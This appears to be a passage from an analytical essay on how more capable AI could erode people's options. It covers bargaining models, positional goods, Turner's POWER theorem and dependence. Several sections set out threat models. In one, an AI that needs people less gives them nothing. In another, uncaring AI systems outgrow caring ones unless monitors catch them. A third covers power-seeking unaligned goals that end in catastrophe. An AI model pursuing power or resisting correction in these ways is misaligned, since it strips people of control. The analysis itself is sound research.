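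More capable models can now get better terms, although the effect is uneven. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic had its Claude models trade real belongings on behalf of 69 employees. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), its strongest model at the time, Opus 4.5, sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than the smaller Haiku 4.5, and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was only $12. The employees hardly noticed the difference and rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of 28 people who were represented by Opus in one trial market and Haiku in another, 11 preferred Haiku's results. A designer who relied on complaints to detect bad bargains could therefore miss many of them.

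Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When a GPT-5.2 seller faced a weaker OpenAI model as the buyer instead of another GPT-5.2, the buyer's share of the gain fell from 37.9 to 35.2 percent. But this advantage did not hold across companies. Alibaba's most capable model was the weakest seller against other companies' models, keeping only 27 percent of the gain. The patience written into the models' instructions accounted for 90 percent of the variation in shares that the experiment's design explained. These results suggest that general capability is a poor guide to who gets the better deal, but they are only indirect evidence about a person facing a far stronger AI, because both sides were AI agents.

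### When humanity bargains with AI

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) applies Nash's theory to humanity and AI as a whole. Some people hope that humans and AI will always need each other, so that trade will keep both well off even if the AI cares nothing for people. Mohseni modeled when that would work.

Humans and the AI divide one unit of resources, of which humans get a share x. The human payoff is

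u_H(x) = 1 − e^(−sx),

where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans have all the resources and s is 1, which gives a payoff of about 0.63. AI raises s, so people can reach the same payoff with fewer resources. The share they need is x_h = 1/s. If s is 4, a quarter of the resources is enough.

If humans get a share x of at least x̄, the AI's output is κ(1 − x), where κ is its capability. The threshold x̄ is the share needed to sustain the human labour, institutions and infrastructure the AI relies on. If humans get less, the AI produces only a fraction θ of that output. So θ measures the AI's independence from people, ranging from 0, where it can produce nothing without them, to 1, where it doesn't need them at all.

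Each side may also lose something if bargaining fails. Humans lose a fraction δ of their pre-AI payoff, through fighting or by losing land and energy to the AI. The AI loses γκ, a fraction γ of the most it could produce. The two sides then reach the Nash bargaining solution, weighted by the AI's bargaining power p, a number between 0 and 1. Patience and the ability to make commitments raise p.

People's pre-AI baseline can therefore differ from their disagreement point. If δ is 0.5, people had 0.63 before AI but would get only 0.32 if talks failed. Bargaining guarantees them only the 0.32, so they could accept a peaceful and efficient agreement worth 0.40. That is better than no agreement but worse than if nobody had built the AI. A penalty for losses measured from the disagreement point would be zero. Comparing the outcome with a later shutdown has the same flaw, as in the example of the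 city's electricity supply.

### Why capability drops out

Suppose the AI doesn't care about people and conflict costs it nothing. With human cooperation it produces κ(1 − x), and without any it produces κθ. It gains from cooperating only if

κ(1 − x) > κθ, which simplifies to x < 1 − θ.

People need more than x_h to be better off than before, and the AI needs them to have at least x̄ to be fully productive. A share that satisfies everyone exists only if

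θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

Capability, κ, appears on both sides of the first inequality and cancels. A more capable AI gains more from cooperating, but the amount it can produce alone increases by the same proportion.

With s = 4 and x̄ = 0.05, trade can keep people at their old standard only if θ is below 0.75. At θ = 0.6, an AI with a capability of 10 produces 6 alone and 7 if it gives people 30 percent of the resources. With a capability of 10,000, the figures are 6,000 and 7,000. In both cases the AI gains by giving people that 30 percent, which leaves them better off than before AI. At θ = 0.8, the AI will give up at most 20 percent, so even the best bargain gives people a payoff of only 0.55, below the old 0.63.

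So a thousandfold rise in capability would not by itself change anything in this condition. Mohseni's pessimism comes from also assuming that as AI grows more capable, it needs people less, loses less from conflict, bargains harder and can do people more harm. The assumption that it needs people less is plausible if AI learns to do all human work and robots can build and maintain its hardware. It could be wrong if new kinds of work that only people can do keep appearing.

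Even an AI that needs people may give them little. As p approaches 1, the AI gives people only enough to keep them cooperating. With s = 4, x̄ = 0.05 and δ = 0.5, people then get 0.32, half their pre-AI payoff, even if the AI can produce nothing without them. Mohseni checked 16,384 combinations of parameters. A deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62.3 percent of them, but the parties reached one in only 36.8 percent when the AI did not care about people. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities, but they show how much the AI's bargaining power can matter while the AI still depends on people.

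The AI's dependence is one source of human leverage. The other is γ, the damage people can do if talks fail, and capability matters again here because γ is measured relative to it. If θ is 1 and s is 4, people can stay above their baseline only if γ is greater than 0.25. If they can destroy 3 units of output, γ is 0.3 for an AI with a capability of 10, which is enough. For an AI with a capability of 100, the same damage gives a γ of 0.03, which is too low.

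Whether γ shrinks depends on the kind of loss people can impose on the AI, though. A more productive AI loses more when people cut off half its computing power, so γ need not fall as long as they keep the ability to do so.

### Who holds the leverage

Even if an AI depends on people in general, any particular group of them may gain nothing from that dependence. Suppose two regions can each supply the electricity an AI needs, and each would get a disagreement payoff of 10 without a contract. If one asks for 40, the other can ask for 39, and each has a reason to keep undercutting the other until the price reaches 10. Mohseni proved that when several identical groups can supply the same input, each gets only its disagreement payoff, however badly the AI needs the input.

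Whoever controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere therefore has leverage. If one region had the only suitable power supply, it could ask for much more than 10, and so could the two regions if they negotiated together. Control over advanced chips could also give leverage, but only to the governments or companies that held them. Everyone else would depend on how those governments or companies treated them.

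Mohseni illustrated this with an elite of 5 percent of the population that controls what the AI needs. Even if the AI cares about no one, the elite stays above its pre-AI baseline until θ reaches about 0.92. The rest of the population already needs a strongly caring AI at θ = 0.5. But Mohseni also gave the rest less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. When they had the same bargaining power and cost of conflict as the elite, they needed no care from the AI at θ = 0.5. So control of what the AI needs does not explain the whole gap in this example, although competition between suppliers is one reason most people might have less bargaining power.

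Competition between AI systems can help people, because if several systems want the same human partner, they will bid up the human share, though never above 1 − θ. Once AI no longer needs people, none of the systems would offer them any share.

### How much an AI would have to care

Once trade no longer protects people, they can stay above their old standard in a mutually beneficial relationship only if the AI cares about them. In the model, an AI with alignment α puts a weight of α on the human payoff and 1 − α on its own output, so an AI with α = 1 cares only about people.

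Suppose θ is 1. To bring people up to their baseline, the AI gives up κx_h of output and people receive b_H, which is their pre-AI payoff of 0.63. For the AI to consider this worthwhile, α must be at least

κx_h ÷ (κx_h + b_H).

With s = 4, this is 2.5 ÷ 3.13, or about 0.80, for a capability of 10, and 25 ÷ 25.63, or about 0.98, for a capability of 100. A more capable AI gives up more output for the same human benefit, so it has to care more.

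These numbers depend on the units. Multiplying every human payoff by 10, which changes nothing about people's lives, would make the two results about 0.28 and 0.80. In any fixed units, the requirement still approaches 1 as κ grows. This result depends on the AI having what Mohseni calls insatiable goals, which make extra resources ever more valuable to it relative to their value to people. When Mohseni repeated the parameter checks with an AI whose goals did not become more valuable as its capability grew, none of the combinations required an α of 0.9 or more.

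Even a sufficiently caring AI might not last, because it gives up resources that an uncaring one would keep. Suppose AI systems spread in proportion to the resources they keep, and caring systems leave people a quarter of the resources while uncaring ones leave nothing. If monitors catch half of the uncaring systems and take 40 percent of what those systems have, the expected penalty is 20 percent. That is less than the 25 percent they keep by not caring, so the uncaring systems take over. If the monitors catch 70 percent, the expected penalty rises to 28 percent and the uncaring systems die out when they are rare. This assumes that resources drive growth, but developers also choose which systems to copy, and they could choose the caring ones.

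### When one side is growing stronger

A deal that benefits both sides today may collapse because one side will be stronger tomorrow. Political scientists call this a commitment problem and use it to explain why states sometimes fight wars that leave both worse off. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard account, and *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) develops it. A rising state may promise to keep today's terms, but it will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger. The declining state knows this and may prefer to fight while it still can.

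Suppose people and an AI split 100 evenly this year, and people can still stop the AI from becoming more powerful. If they stop it, each side will get 50 again next year. If they don't, the total will grow to 300, but the AI will be able to get 280 without a deal, while people will still be able to get only 10. The Nash solution will then give people 15. The AI could promise people 100 next year, which would leave both sides much better off than if people stopped it. But nothing will force the AI to keep that promise, so people stop it, and both sides lose the extra 200.

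An enforceable contract would solve the problem. In Mohseni's model, if the AI can commit to giving people a future share, they stop it only when no deal would have left both sides better off. But a contract is hard to enforce against a party that may later outsmart the enforcer. People would also get better terms by negotiating early, since the terms will reflect each side's power at the time.

Making the AI care about people also works, but partial success can make matters worse. In Mohseni's numerical example, people wastefully stopped the AI in 65 percent of the possible future situations when it didn't care about them at all. When α, the degree to which the AI cares about people, was 0.8, this rose to 86 percent, because the AI treated them so well that they had more to lose from any change. The share fell to 43 percent at 0.99 and to zero at 0.998 and above. The example assumes that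 humanity can act as one party in deciding to stop the AI, which may be hard for rival companies and governments. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the commitment problem to rival states and argues that when one state gets close to superintelligence, there is a significant risk that others will attack first.

### Objections to the model

One objection comes from comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that the supply of AI will always be limited, so it will make sense to use AI where its advantage is greatest and leave other work to people. Mohseni replies that this shows only that people add something, so θ is below 1. But they have to add enough to pay for what they need. With s = 4, human cooperation must account for more than a quarter of the AI's output.

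I think the disagreement is mainly about property. In the usual textbook case, both parties own their resources securely and can refuse to trade, so trade cannot leave either one worse off. In Mohseni's model, people may lose resources if talks fail. Smith allows for a similar exception if energy can be turned into more computing, because starving people and using their energy for AI might then be advantageous.

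Another objection is that economic growth will let people live on fewer resources. If s rises to 100, people need only 1 percent of the resources to live as well as before, and trade can protect them until θ reaches 0.99, provided x̄ is no larger than 1 percent. Growth also limits how much the AI must care about people. If s and κ rise together and remain equal, an α of about 0.73 is enough even when the AI has all the bargaining power. Mohseni accepts this but points out that an AI that neither cares about people nor needs them would not give up even 1 percent. Technology may also not be able to keep reducing people's need for land, food and energy forever.

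Matthew Barnett has argued that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that this holds if the AI's goals are limited and people want only consumption. But if people also want to be able to correct the AI, it has to care enough to accept correction, and it has to care more as the corrections become more effective.

Institutions might protect people even if the AI has no concern for them. The economist Robin Hanson hopes that both sides will respect a common law and that people will live off their property. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts and own property, so that both sides gain from continued trade. Mohseni answers that such rights hold only while the AI gains more from trading than from breaking the rules, and its gains from trade disappear as θ approaches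 1. After that, the law needs an enforcer that can impose penalties large enough to deter the AI. If the enforcer is another AI, people depend on that AI's concern for them. If AI remains a tool under human control, other people must bargain with whoever controls it and depend on that group's concern instead.

This is a fair account of what institutions need, but it doesn't show that they will fail. People can impose losses that grow with an AI's output, such as by taxing its income or taking away its computing power, and those losses would not become trivial just because the AI became more productive.

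Mohseni concedes that a powerful AI may leave people alone. If the AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have, then δ is 0 and people's disagreement payoff equals their pre-AI payoff. They may receive little or nothing from the AI's growing wealth, but they won't be worse off than before it existed. A rule that preserved what people could attain without the AI, even if the AI turned against them, would therefore guarantee them at least that much in any bargain. It would not protect their share of the gains, or the terms of a deal they had come to rely on. People's disagreement payoff could also fall without any attack, because an AI that outbids them for land, energy or materials raises δ through ordinary purchases.

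## Which options shrink when someone else grows stronger?

People can also lose out to a stronger AI without dealing with it, because some things can go to only a few of those who want them. If an AI buys the last house for sale on a street for its owner, nobody else can have it, even though every other buyer still has the same savings and right to make an offer. Many other options, such as baking bread or learning Spanish, don't shrink when someone else becomes more capable.

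### Positional goods

A positional good is one whose availability or value to one person depends on how much others have. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but never defined it precisely. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs Hirsch's meaning as a scarce good whose supply can't increase much without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. Old master paintings, beautiful landscapes and leadership jobs are examples. When supply can't grow to meet demand, such goods go to whoever ranks highest in something else, usually money, though for jobs it may be qualifications.

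The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift gave the term another meaning in *Equality, Priority, and Positional Goods* (2006). For them, a good is positional if its value to its owner depends on how much of it the owner has compared with other people. Education is one of their examples. What someone learns while earning a degree stays the same however many other people have one, but the degree helps less in getting a job once every other applicant has one too.

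The two definitions can cover the same good for different reasons. Drissen's example in *A Losing Game* is a beachfront property, which is positional in Hirsch's sense because nobody can make more beachfront, and in Brighouse and Swift's sense if its value to the owner depends on how many others have one. Tyssedal adds that people use many of Brighouse and Swift's goods to compete for Hirsch's, as when applicants use degrees to compete for a job. A stronger AI could therefore harm people by taking the job or by making their degrees count for less.

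### An auction for one plot

Suppose a person has 100 to spend on the only plot of land for sale in a village, and their strongest rival is an AI with a budget of 80. The auctioneer raises the price until one bidder is left, so the person wins at just over 80. Then the AI's budget rises to 8,000, all of which it is willing to spend. The person still has 100 and may still bid, but their chance of getting the plot has fallen from certainty to zero.

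| The AI's budget | Does the person get the plot? | Person's money afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Yes | About 20 |
| 95 | Yes | About 5 |
| 200 | No | 100 |
| 8,000 | No | 100 |

The person starts to lose out before the AI's budget overtakes theirs, because they have to pay more for the plot. Most of the AI's hundredfold gain comes after its budget passes 100 and makes no further difference to this person, though it would matter to someone with 5,000 to spend.

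Getting richer may not help. If the person's budget rises to 1,000 while the AI's rises to 8,000, the person is ten times richer than before, but the AI still outbids them for the plot. Money is a positional good in this auction, and Brighouse and Swift, quoted in Freiman's *Priority and Position* (2014), warn that growth in the total amount of such a good can't be relied on to improve the position of those who have least of it.

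Weakening the AI may not help either, since cutting its budget from 8,000 to 200 would not return the plot. Tyssedal gives a similar example in which ten people compete for three attractive jobs and employers choose by education. Narrowing the gaps in education without changing the order leaves the same three people with the jobs. If the gaps disappear, employers need another way to choose, and nobody can tell in advance whom it will favour. This counts against Brighouse and Swift's claim that taking a positional good from those with the most always benefits those with less in some respect.

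The village could protect the person completely by drawing lots for the plot among its residents, which would make the AI's budget irrelevant. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) analyses a related scheme in which people claim a scarce public good with points they cannot trade. Each person's share of the good then depends on their share of the points, however rich anyone else becomes.

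### Does a penalty detect the lost plot?

How the designer describes the option determines whether an impact penalty detects the loss. If the protected option is "may bid 100 for the plot", the person still has it, so the penalty is zero. If it is "gets the plot if they try", the person's chance of success falls from 1 to 0, the largest possible loss on a single goal.

Only the second is an option in the sense used here. So if everyone is to keep every option, as the opening puzzle assumes, the AI can become a thousand times richer, but it must not outbid anyone for something they could otherwise have had.

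A penalty can fail even with the right description if there are several strong bidders. Suppose two AIs each have 8,000. If either one does nothing, the other still gets the plot, so neither AI's bid leaves the person worse off than if that AI had done nothing. A penalty calculated separately for each AI is therefore zero for both. A penalty calculated for the two together would include the loss, but someone would have to apply it across companies that may be competitors.

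### Contests

In a contest, people spend money or effort to compete, and only some can win. Lawsuits, elections and job applications are all contests, but they differ in how much a stronger rival matters.

Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) suggests that further legal spending might achieve almost nothing once both sides have spent enough, because the outcome would then depend mostly on the evidence and arguments. In war, by contrast, the bigger spender might almost always win once forces are large enough, because the weaker side could no longer win by luck.

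The table shows how these possibilities could affect someone who spends 10 on a dispute in which both sides have equally good arguments. In the first column of results, a side that spends x has a weight of x ÷ (x + 5), and its chance of winning is its share of the two sides' combined weight. In the next column, its chance of winning is its share of the total spending.

| Opponent spends | Spending soon stops helping | Chance equals share of spending | Bigger spender wins |
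|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 45% | 33% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 0.1% | 0% |

A thousandfold increase in the opponent's spending could therefore reduce the person's chance by a fifth or almost eliminate it. The person can still file the same documents and make the same arguments in every case. Court rules that limit what extra spending can achieve, such as a cap on the length of submissions, could make the first column more realistic.

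Contests can also be wasteful. If both sides raise their spending from 10 to 10,000, each still has a 50 percent chance of winning, and they have spent an extra 19,980 between them. As Hirsch put it, "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better". Someone who buys an AI lawyer to match the other side's may keep the same chance of winning but be worse off by the price of the lawyer.

For jobs, the size of an AI's lead over humans may not matter. If an outstanding AI joins ten applicants for three jobs, it gets one. The third-ranked applicant misses out, the top two are still hired, and the other seven would not have been hired anyway. The result is the same whether the AI is slightly better than the best human or a thousand times better. But if the AI can run as three copies, the copies take all three jobs. Drissen, following the philosopher Harel Ben Shahar, distinguishes goods like jobs,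 for which only rank matters, from goods like housing, for which the size of the gap matters too.

Elections limit each person to one vote, but campaigns still compete to persuade voters. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Phil Trammell noted that people who want political or religious influence can get into an arms race over what others believe. If one side's campaigning becomes much more effective, its opponents can still vote and campaign as before, but their candidate is less likely to win.

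### Rank itself

Some people value a high rank for its own sake. However much an economy produces, only 5 percent of people can be in the top 5 percent of anything, so anyone who rises in rank displaces someone else.

AI may threaten rank less than this suggests, because people choose whom to compare themselves with. Chess players still compete for the world title, even though computers have long been able to beat the champion. A person is more likely to lose status to a neighbour who became rich by owning AI than to the AI itself.

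### What would stay scarce if AI did most of the work?

If AI and robots make most goods very cheap, people may spend more of their money competing for whatever remains scarce. Forethought lists natural resources, natural beaches, historical artefacts, and uncrowded road lanes and flight paths among the goods whose supply would grow slowly or not at all. It also expects that cybersecurity, legal services and marketing could stay valuable, because their value often depends on how much one side has compared with the other.

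Human work could become one of the scarce goods. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), the economist Alex Imas expects people to spend more on services whose value depends on a human providing them, such as teaching, nursing and therapy. In experiments he ran with Kristof Madarasz, people would pay about twice as much for a product when they learned that a randomly chosen group could not get it. In later work with Graelin Mandel, being the only copy raised an art print's value by 44 percent if a human had made it, but by 21 percent if AI was involved. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also predicts that verified human involvement will become a status symbol. If these forecasts are right, someone on an ordinary income might find it harder to hire a human tutor, while tutors would earn more.

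Ordinary land may be less exposed to competition than these examples suggest. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Patel expect that the very rich might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach but would have no interest in ordinary houses around Kansas City. The price of the median American house currently buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. But they add that land could become much more valuable if people start filling the world with solar panels and robot factories.

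Automation can make land more or less expensive. In Song's model, people divide their resources among an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as the use of land, and everything else. Land rents rise only if automation reduces total spending on the automated good, which leaves people more to spend on land. If the automated good halves in price and people buy three times as much, they spend 50% more on it and rents fall.

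Who gets the land depends on both wealth and ownership. Once demand for the automated good has settled, and if people value land as much as the remaining goods, the model gives a simple rule:

share of land used = ½ × share of purchasing power + ½ × share of land owned.

Suppose a household has 1 percent of a town's purchasing power. It uses 1 percent of the town's land if it also owns 1 percent, and 0.5 percent if it owns none. Then others become so much richer that the household's share of purchasing power falls to 0.001 percent. If it owns land, it now chooses to use about half of it and rent out the rest at a very high price. It could keep using all its land unless something, such as a tax on the land's new value, forced it to sell. If it owns no land, its use falls to 0.0005 percent of the town's land, and it can't choose to keep using as much as before. Owning a scarce good before others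 grow stronger can therefore protect access to it, which helps homeowners much more than renters.

### When must one agent's gain be another's loss?

In some of these examples both sides could gain, while in others one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a project by Jacob Stavrianos that Alexander Turner supervised, proves a theorem about when power is scarce in this way.

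The theorem uses a measure called POWER, in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word. A player's POWER is the best expected reward it could get against the strategies the other players are using, averaged over the goals it might have:

POWERᵢ = average over i's goals of [the largest expected reward i could get, given the others' strategies].

This resembles expected options because it takes the others' behaviour as given. Turner first considered assuming that everyone else would work against the player, which would have been closer to worst-case options, but decided that this wasn't quite right.

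A game is constant-sum if the players' rewards always add up to the same total, c. In chess, for example, one player's win is the other's loss. The theorem states that in such games

POWER₁ + POWER₂ + … + POWERₙ ≥ c,

and that the two sides are equal exactly when the players are at a Nash equilibrium. At a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy, whichever of its possible goals it has.

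A player's best reply to the others earns at least as much as its current strategy. The players' POWER therefore adds up to at least their total actual payoff, which is c. If the two totals are equal, no player has a better reply, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

### Matching pennies

For example, in the game of matching pennies, a person and an AI each choose heads or tails. The person wins 1 from the AI if the coins match, and the AI wins 1 from the person if they differ, so the rewards always add up to 0. Each player has only one goal, so there is no need to average over goals.

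| The AI's strategy | The person's strategy | Person's POWER | AI's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | Always heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Random | Always heads | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Random | Random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both always play heads, the person is already winning, and the AI could win by switching to tails. Each has a POWER of 1, though they can't both win the same round. If the AI starts choosing at random, the person can no longer expect to win more than half the time, and their POWER falls to 0. The AI's POWER remains 1 because it depends on how the person plays, which hasn't changed. The last row is the Nash equilibrium, where neither player makes a mistake the other could exploit.

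The person can play heads or tails throughout. A penalty for reducing the person's available moves would therefore be zero, while a penalty for reducing their chance of winning would apply as soon as the AI began to play at random.

An AI can also grow stronger by gaining a new move. Suppose the AI and a person are both playing at random when the AI gains a move that wins 60 percent of the time whatever the person does. At the new equilibrium, the AI always uses this move. Its POWER rises from 0 to 0.2, and the person's falls from 0 to −0.2. In a constant-sum game, when one player gains POWER from one equilibrium to another, the other players lose the same amount in total.

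The result can be the opposite when the players share a goal. Suppose the AI also wins 1 when the coins match and loses 1 when they don't. If the AI plays at random, the person's POWER is 0. If the AI becomes a better partner by reliably playing heads, the person can match it every time, and their POWER rises to 1.

Stavrianos suspected that total POWER is as high as possible when players have identical rewards, but this seems to require good coordination too. If both players in the shared game choose at random, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so this is also an equilibrium, but their total POWER is 0 instead of 2. For games where the players' goals partly conflict, Stavrianos and Turner only conjectured that power becomes scarcer as goals diverge.

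### Does the theorem state the obvious?

One reader of Stavrianos's post objected that the theorem only formalises the obvious point that playing better in a constant-sum game leaves less for everyone else. Turner replied that he hadn't believed the theorem at first, because he had expected the players' total POWER to be constant whatever they did, when it is constant only at equilibrium. He was also pleased to have a proof that used the same idea of power as his earlier results about single agents. The reader then became a little more enthusiastic, but pointed out that the definition requires working out what the other players will do.

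Another reader found it odd that total POWER is highest when everyone plays badly, and suggested measuring each player's share of the fixed total. Turner saw no problem, since worse play gives everyone more mistakes to exploit.

The first objection is fair about the conclusion. The theorem shows that gains and losses balance if a game is constant-sum and the players are at equilibrium. It is most useful for making those conditions explicit, but it is not evidence that people and AI are playing such a game.

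Drissen argues that even competitions for positional goods are rarely strictly zero-sum. She imagines Ana and Ben competing to lead a political party. If this is Ana's lifelong dream and Ben cares less about it, Ana gains more by winning than Ben loses. Drissen therefore prefers to call such competitions "win-lose". The theorem's exact balance would not hold for them, but Ana's win would still deny Ben the position.

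### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Stavrianos's theorem grew out of Turner's earlier argument that powerful agents will eventually get in each other's way. Turner imagines two agents, Ogre and Giant, each of which seeks as much power as possible for itself. Their goals look identical, but they compete, as two people who each want all the coffee would, because each can achieve more by controlling resources that the other would otherwise use.

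Turner extended this to AI as the catastrophic convergence conjecture: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." A goal is unaligned here if an agent pursuing it perfectly would not do what people want, and a catastrophe is something that destroys people's ability to get what they want. Most goals are easier to achieve with more control over the future. After a certain point, an agent can get more control only by taking it from others.

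The word "tend" allows for exceptions. An AI whose goal was best served by doing nothing would be harmless even if the goal was wrong. An AI that wanted to hurt people would be catastrophic because of that goal, not because it needed power for something else.

The theorem supports the inference that competition leads to loss, but only in constant-sum games. It doesn't show that an AI would reach the point where it could gain only at others' expense. Turner has since warned that both this post and Stavrianos's treat reward functions as if they specified an AI's goals, which he now considers a serious misconception about how training works. The conjecture is therefore better evidence about ideal agents pursuing a goal than about the systems companies train.

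### When strength alone decides

Auctions and courts have rules that limit what a stronger party can do. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (2007), by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, models an economy without such rules. Agents are ranked by strength, and a stronger agent can take whatever it likes from a weaker one, but each agent can consume only a limited amount.

An allocation is an equilibrium if nobody wants to take more from a weaker agent or from the goods that nobody holds. If the strongest agent chooses what it wants most, then the next strongest chooses from what is left, and so on, the result is an equilibrium.

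Suppose a person and an AI share 100 hectares of land, and each can use up to 60. While the person is stronger, they take 60 and the AI gets 40. If the AI becomes slightly stronger than the person, the AI takes 60 and the person gets 40. If the AI then becomes a thousand times stronger, nothing changes, because it still can't use more than 60. But if it also becomes able to use all 100, the person gets nothing.

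In this model, an AI that is already the strongest harms people further by growing stronger only if it also wants more. This fits Bales's view that the danger from an AI's resource use depends on how much its goals require. Piccione and Rubinstein also proved that the jungle's outcome is efficient, meaning nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off. Efficiency doesn't help the person with no land, since giving them any would leave the AI with less.

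A market with very unequal budgets can produce a similar result, because the richest buyer effectively chooses first. The main difference is that the person outbid in the auction keeps their 100 and can spend it on something else, while an agent in the jungle can lose everything to a stronger agent.

### How much of ordinary life is constant-sum?

Hirsch probably exaggerated the importance of positional goods. In *Standing on each other's shoulders?*, Gershuny (1978) rejected Hirsch's view that economic growth is only a rise in the price of scarce positional goods. In *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, Lee (2016) argued that Hirsch defined positional goods far too broadly, and that people might have to accept that not everyone can have a holiday home in the Hamptons.

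How much someone loses also depends on whether they can find a substitute. If the person who lost the auction can buy a similar plot in the next village, they can no longer live on the plot they wanted, but they can still live somewhere pleasant. A penalty that protected every specific goal would therefore overstate many losses, while one that protected only broad goals would miss the loss of a family home.

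Most everyday goods are far from the constant-sum end. Growing more food, curing more diseases or making more films for one person doesn't usually leave less for another. Fixed-supply goods don't dominate the economy today. Mining, for example, makes up only 1.2 percent of American GDP, according to Forethought.

But spending is a poor guide to importance. A custody case, an election or the sale of a family's land may happen only once in many years and still shape people's lives long afterward. Such contests are near the constant-sum end, and some of them decide who owns property and who makes the laws.

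An option that is not a contest today can also become one. Wheat is plentiful enough that people don't have to compete to bake bread, partly because farmland has few more profitable uses. If AI systems could profitably cover that land with solar panels and data centres, people would have to outbid them for it, and bread would become more expensive.

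## Can people keep their options and lose control through dependence?

People can keep every option they had and still lose control if they come to depend on an AI to supply or permit those options. In the earlier example, a town lived as well with an AI running its farms and clinics as it had before, but its residents could no longer do the work themselves, so they would find it hard to refuse the AI anything.

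### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to describing anyone simply as "powerful". The same person may dominate one neighbour and give in to another, so power is a property of a relationship. In Emerson's theory, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A).

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants the things A can provide or withhold. It falls with how easily B can get them elsewhere, taking into account what B would have to give up to do so. Someone building a house depends on a bank more if they badly want the house, and less if other banks will lend. Emerson gave no exact formula for combining these two factors because he thought experiments would have to settle it.

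This definition doesn't include A's general ability, so a thousandfold improvement in an AI gives it more power over a person only if the person comes to want more from it or loses other ways of getting what it provides. A much better AI could easily cause both, by offering more and by putting its human competitors out of business.

Even a gift can create dependence. Suppose an AI invents a drug that raises a patient's chance of recovery from 50 to 90 percent, and nobody else can make it. Without the AI, the patient would still have a 50 percent chance, so a penalty for reducing what people can achieve on their own would be zero. But the patient might agree to a great deal to keep the extra 40 percentage points. The AI's leverage is limited because a patient who refuses is no worse off than before the drug existed. That limit disappears if the hospital stops offering the old treatment and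 refusing leaves the patient with a 20 percent chance.

Two parties usually depend on each other, and Emerson measured A's advantage as A's power over B minus B's power over A. Even when they depend on each other equally, each can still demand a lot if both needs are strong. If the dependence is unequal, four changes can even it out. B can want less from A, B can find other suppliers, A can come to want more from B, or A can lose its alternatives to B. A coalition among the people A could otherwise turn to can remove those alternatives.

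People may also get used to their position without improving it. Emerson used the term "cost reduction" for a change in the weaker party's values that continues until the stronger party's demands no longer hurt. His examples include the "painless" loss of freedom among members of low castes. If he was right, people's contentment with an AI is weak evidence that they could refuse it.

An AI can become more powerful in this sense while people's expected options stay the same. People may lose the skills or infrastructure they would need without the AI, their actions may stop affecting results, or institutions may stop needing people.

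### Losing the means to act alone

A driver who has followed a navigation app for a year may be unable to find the way without it. That loss is small, because the driver can buy a map or ask someone. The loss is more serious when a whole community loses a skill, because nobody is left to ask.

People can lose control through dependence even when each person chooses sensibly. Suppose a human clinic needs 1,000 patients to stay open and has 1,200, and an AI clinic opens that offers slightly better care. After 201 patients switch to get that better care, the human clinic closes, and everyone in the town depends on the AI, including the 999 people who never chose it.

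How much power this gives the AI depends on how long people would need to recover. If residents could relearn to grow vegetables in one season but would need ten years to train a surgeon, the AI's threat to stop farming would be much weaker than its threat to stop performing surgery. Someone who needs surgery in the second month can't wait ten years, so a measure of stand-alone options should specify how long after the AI's withdrawal it applies. The town's figure might be 0.20 in the first month and return to 0.50 after ten years.

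### When people's actions stop affecting the result

Suppose residents can petition their town for a new clinic. Then an AI takes over planning and ignores petitions.

| | Chance of a clinic with a petition | Chance without one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| After the AI | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

Residents who petition for a clinic are as likely to get one as before, but they would now be just as likely to get one without petitioning. Dahl measures power as the difference an action makes to the probability of a result, so the residents' power over the decision has fallen from 0.4 to zero.

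Empowerment measures this kind of influence without a list of goals. It is the mutual information between an agent's actions and later states of the world, meaning how much knowing the action helps to predict the state. For actions a and later states s,

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) · p(s | a) · log₂ [p(s | a) / p(s)],

summed over every pair of a and s. If a switch is equally likely to be up or down and always determines whether a lamp is on, the information is 1 bit. If the lamp obeys the switch only three times in four, it falls to 0.19 bits, and if the lamp turns on and off by itself, to zero. In the petition example, if residents petition half the time, it falls from about 0.15 bits to zero.

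The original definition of empowerment uses whichever way of choosing actions gives the most information. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the information in the actions an agent actually takes, called effective empowerment. The paper argues that this measure can detect losses that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation miss. A state can stay reachable because other agents or outside forces bring it about, even though the person no longer decides whether it happens.

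A good enough list of goals would often reveal the loss too. Before the AI, residents who didn't want a clinic could stay silent and have a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. Now they have a 50 percent chance, so a penalty that protected both "get a clinic" and "avoid a clinic" would apply.

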